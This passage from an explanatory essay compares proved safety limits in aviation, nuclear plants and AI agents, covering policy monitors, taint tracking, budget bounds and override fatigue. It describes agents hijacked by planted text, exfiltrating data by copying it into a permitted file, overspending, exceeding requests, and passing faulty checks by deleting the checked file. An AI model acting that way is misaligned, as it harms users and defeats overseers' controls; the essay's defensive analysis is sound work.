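| Third (from 1980) | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Fourth (from 1988) | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The second-generation figures are older than the others, because those aircraft now fly too little for Airbus to calculate a rate.

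The fourth generation's ten-year average of zero loss-of-control accidents is probably not luck. Fourth-generation jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone and must have passed 100 million over the decade. At the third generation's rate, 100 million flights would produce about six such accidents, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 400. The fourth generation did have such accidents earlier, including the 2009 crash of Air France 447, which falls outside the ten-year average. Over the whole period since 1958, Airbus puts the fourth generation's rate of fatal loss of control 91 percent below the third's.

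It is harder to say how much of that is due to envelope protection. Both generations flew through the same decade, so worldwide improvements in training and regulation should have helped both. But the airlines that buy the newest jets may also train their crews better, and newer jets differ in more than their flight controls. Airbus, whose aircraft made 79 percent of the fourth generation's flights in 2025, has an interest in the comparison, though it also credits regulation, safety culture and training. Its count leaves out suicide and sabotage, and it places the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, so the two MAX crashes count against the older group.

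The terrain figures have a different explanation. The rate of flying into terrain fell by 87 percent between the second generation of aircraft and the third, which had no envelope protection. The third generation did have displays that showed crews where they were and a system that warned them of rising ground. These devices inform pilots but leave the decision to them, so no proof about the devices could guarantee that the aircraft would avoid the terrain.

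### Limits that act when nobody does

Fighter pilots can faint in a hard turn, so they need more than a warning. According to DefenceTalk, US Air Force F-16s crashed into terrain 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. The Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed a system that compares the jet's projected path with a digital map of the ground. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control and pulls the aircraft up.

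AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The counts probably differ because they date from different times and cover different aircraft. Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, but some saves are hard to dispute. Popular Science describes two pilots who were unconscious when the system took over, one at about 2,600 feet above the ground and the other at about 4,000. Both regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

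AFRL also says that flying into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. That is a developer's estimate, and a dozen or so saves can't confirm the 98 percent without a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

Nuclear engineers have tried to remove the need for quick action by the crew. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself after an accident for about 72 hours with no operator action and no outside power. That is about 30 times as long as the relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open. Water stored above the core flows down by gravity, and heat leaves the building by natural circulation, so emergency cooling does not need pumps. After about three days, someone has to refill a tank.

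The figure comes from analysis of the accidents that the designers considered, not from an accident record. A reactor that needs no human action may still allow harmful actions. A design without emergency pumps rules out the Three Mile Island crew's mistake of turning one off, but mechanics could still leave a valve in the wrong position months before an accident.

### What a proof about a limit says

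The useful theorem about a limit has a simple form: starting from a safe state, no sequence of commands leads to a named forbidden state. To prove it, engineers look for an *invariant*, a set of states with three properties:

1. The system starts inside the set.
2. From any state in the set, every possible command leaves the system in the set.
3. The set contains no forbidden state.

If all three hold, the system can never leave the set and so can never reach a forbidden state, however many commands it receives.

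Suppose the hospital caps its drug spending at $50,000 a month. The forbidden states are those in which the month's total exceeds $50,000, and the invariant is that the total is at or below the cap. The total starts each month at zero. When an order for *x* dollars arrives, the gate refuses it if adding *x* would put the total over the cap. Otherwise it allows the order and adds *x* to the total. Either way, the total stays at or below $50,000.

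The second step covers every possible command, so the proof assumes nothing about the sender. It holds whether the sender is a careful pharmacist, a hurried one, a thief with a stolen login or an AI model with aims of its own. In the formula for residual risk, *A* no longer includes any assumption about how attentive anyone is.

Physical limits are harder to prove than the hospital's limit. The hospital's total changes only when the gate changes it, provided that no order can bypass the gate. But an F-16 in a steep dive at 300 feet hasn't hit the ground yet, and no command will save it. The invariant therefore has to exclude every state from which a crash is unavoidable, and finding those states requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves.

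### Proved limits for AI agents

Developers can set at least four kinds of limit on an AI agent. For the hospital, they might look like this:

| Limit | What a proof could show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | The agent never sends patient records outside the hospital | It sends the wrong record to a doctor inside |
| Isolated test environment | Nothing the agent does in a test reaches a real supplier | Somebody connects the test to the live system |
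| Spending cap | The month's orders never exceed the cap | The money goes on the wrong drugs |
| Second approval | No opioid order leaves without two approvals | Both pharmacists approve without reading |

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) proves properties much like those in the middle column for a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each action against written rules. One rule blocks a message if it goes to an outsider, carries sensitive data and was influenced by untrusted text. Another blocks a protected action unless there is a recorded approval. An action that the rules deny never runs, whatever the agent was trying to do. This guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor before taking effect and the monitor's record of events is accurate. A rule requiring approval before any deletion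 would probably have saved PocketOS's database, if the agent's commands to the cloud host had gone through such a monitor.

These rules can make an agent less useful. On a benchmark in which attackers plant text to hijack agents, Palumbo and colleagues used the rules to cut the attackers' success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. On an airline customer-service benchmark, however, the rules raised the agents' average success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, perhaps because an agent can correct itself after a refusal.

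A rule that checks each action separately can fail to stop a harmful plan with several steps. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a harmless report but not a confidential inventory. If the agent copies the inventory into the report file and then uploads the report, the upload command is the same as the permitted one. The paper's system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and tracks which files it reads and writes. The "sensitive" label stays on the inventory data when it is copied, so the system refuses to upload the report once it contains that data.

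Sistla and colleagues used an AI model to find proofs of seven properties of their 24 rules, and a proof checker to confirm them. One property is that data marked secret never enters the agent's working memory. When a property is false, the search can return a sequence of actions that reaches the forbidden state, so the rule writers can see what to fix. In tests on recorded coding tasks, the system stopped all 344 attacks whose actions it could trace, and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. An AI monitor with its default settings caught 91.6 percent of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs.

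The largest proof of this kind covers software that keeps the virtual machines of Amazon's cloud customers apart, which Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. The engineers proved that one machine cannot read or change another's private data during the operations that start, run and shut down a machine, assuming that the compiler and the hardware are correct. The proof is 330,000 lines long, according to AWS (2026). The proof would not have prevented Anthropic's cyber-test incidents, which began with a configuration error. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside an isolated environment cut its approval prompts by 84 percent, but that this works only if somebody has configured the environment correctly.

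Spending caps look like the easiest limit to prove, yet agents overspend often enough for *Token Budgets* (2026) to have collected 63 cases. Its proof covers the abstract design of a budget, not the running program. Part of the difficulty is that agents repeat work. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, consider agents whose later steps can send work back to earlier ones. If step *i* may make *mᵢ* attempts, and the whole job may send work back at most *R* times, the total number of attempts is at most

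(*R* + 1) × (*m₁* + *m₂* + … + *mₙ*)

Five steps with three attempts each and two returns therefore make at most 45 attempts. If each attempt can cost no more than $2, the job can cost no more than $90, and its owner knows this in advance. The limit on returns has to apply to the whole job, because if each step had its own allowance, work could pass back and forth between two steps forever.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must submit, with every action, a proof that its contract will still hold afterwards. A small program checks the proof before the action is carried out. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that limits spending to 2,000 euros and allows the family's passport to be sent only to the consulate. If a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the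 agent cannot produce a valid proof, so the passport is not sent, even if nothing in the system recognizes the fraud. The guarantee assumes that the tools are described accurately, so a booking service that charged more than it declared could still push spending over the limit.

### What gets past a limit

These proofs cover only the states that someone thought to forbid. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. Every action could then satisfy the contract and still leave the family with a hotel room in the wrong week. In the hospital, a cap of 100 packs stops an order for 500 but not an order for 50 when the ward needs 5. Lowering the cap to 10 would catch that mistake, but it would also block larger orders needed in a winter emergency.

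Rules about files and messages can't catch harm that depends on what the content means. An agent that puts malicious code into a file it has permission to edit breaks no rule about where data may go. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22 percent in the other require someone to judge the content, so no formal monitor could handle them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* noticed a milder version of this problem, in which agents stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked.

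The winter emergency shows why limits often need an override. Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should have one. In normal operation, an Airbus's computers keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope however hard the pilot pulls, whereas Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners resist but yield to enough force. Adding an override weakens the theorem about the hospital's cap, which then guarantees only that no order above the cap leaves unless a pharmacist has overridden it. How much protection remains depends on when pharmacists use the override.

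Users will learn from false alarms to press the override. Suppose 1 agent run in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor stops every harmful run and 4.7 percent of the others. It will stop about 48 of every 1,000 runs, and only one of those will be harmful. A user who has overridden 47 pointless refusals is likely to override the next one too, much as the programmers in the file-handling reports switched off their prompts. Fighter engineers also worried about false alarms. Air Combat Command requires the ground-collision system to activate only when needed to prevent a crash, and the system waits until the last instant.

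Protections also fail. Air France 447 lost its protection when the crew most needed it. The ground-collision avoidance system depends on satellite positioning and a terrain map, according to AFRL, so it can't avoid a hill that is missing from the map. MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down function, shows that an automatic intervention can cause a crash when its sensor is wrong. Engineers therefore have to ask what each limit will do with false data. A spending gate that loses its running total can safely block all spending, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying.

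The people who write and maintain the limits make the largest group of remaining mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, warns that a layer with no judgment "will execute these defects exactly as written". Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for such defects in their own work and found 47 faulty checks in a catalogue of software that had shipped and passed review. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, missed one because it looked only for the kinds of citation already on its reference list. Others gave a pass when the thing they were supposed to check did not exist, so an agent could pass by deleting the file. They also found six cases in which somebody had declared a limit where it could be read, but no code enforced it.

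These latent errors are still easier to prevent or catch than the mistakes they replace. A pharmacist approving an order has a few seconds, while someone writing a rule has days. A colleague can review the rule before it does any harm, and a proof tool can search it for a route to the forbidden state. Good rules take a long time to develop, though. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a system of access rules for the Linux operating system, took about five years.

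### Training, reporting, staffing and AI checks

Rules can't cover most of what pilots and pharmacists decide, and for those decisions organizations rely on measures that nobody can prove work. Airlines began training crews to cooperate in the 1970s, and this training became standard in the 1980s. Baker and colleagues think it helped to reduce pilots' mistakes. Training can help a crew handle a situation that no engineer foresaw. But its effects fade, and an airline has to repeat it for each new pilot, whereas a company can install a limit once for all its users.

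Incident reporting works indirectly, by collecting near misses that accident tables leave out and that often show where a limit is missing. NASA runs a confidential scheme through which American pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes and near misses. If the hospital's pharmacists reported each order they had nearly approved at ten times the right quantity, the hospital would know which drugs needed a lower cap. But they will report honestly only if they expect no punishment, which is the difficulty Segal raised about Binance's engineers.

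Staffing decisions create many of the conditions in which people err, as they did for the overworked operator at Texas City. A provable limit is possible here too, although it would restrict managers instead of operators. A rostering program could block managers from assigning anyone an eighth consecutive shift, and its developers could prove that no sequence of requests gets round the rule, but not that the people covering the extra shifts had slept.

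AI can also check people's work. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect model is worth having as a second check, because a hazard gets through only if both the person and the model miss it. If a laboratory worker misses 20 percent of hazards and the model misses 30 percent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. If a tired night worker misses half, together they miss 15 percent. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent.

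The multiplication assumes that the person and the model make unrelated mistakes, and Radpour names over-reliance as the main way this assumption fails. If the laboratory worker showed the same dependence as Skitka's students, about 39 percent, the worker would miss 51 percent of the hazards the model failed to mention, and the pair would miss about 15 percent of all hazards instead of 6. That is still better than the 20 percent the worker would miss alone, but the gain shrinks from 14 percentage points to under 5. The hospital could reduce the dependence by showing pharmacists the model's opinion only after they have recorded their own.

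An AI reviewer can assess whether a drug suits the patient, which no cap can do, but it offers no guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a modest result about combining the two. If an action must pass both a fixed rule and an AI reviewer, the reviewer can block more actions but can never let through one that the rule would have stopped, however bad or easily fooled the reviewer is. The hospital could therefore add an AI reviewer behind its cap without weakening the proof, though the reviewer would wrongly refuse some good orders.
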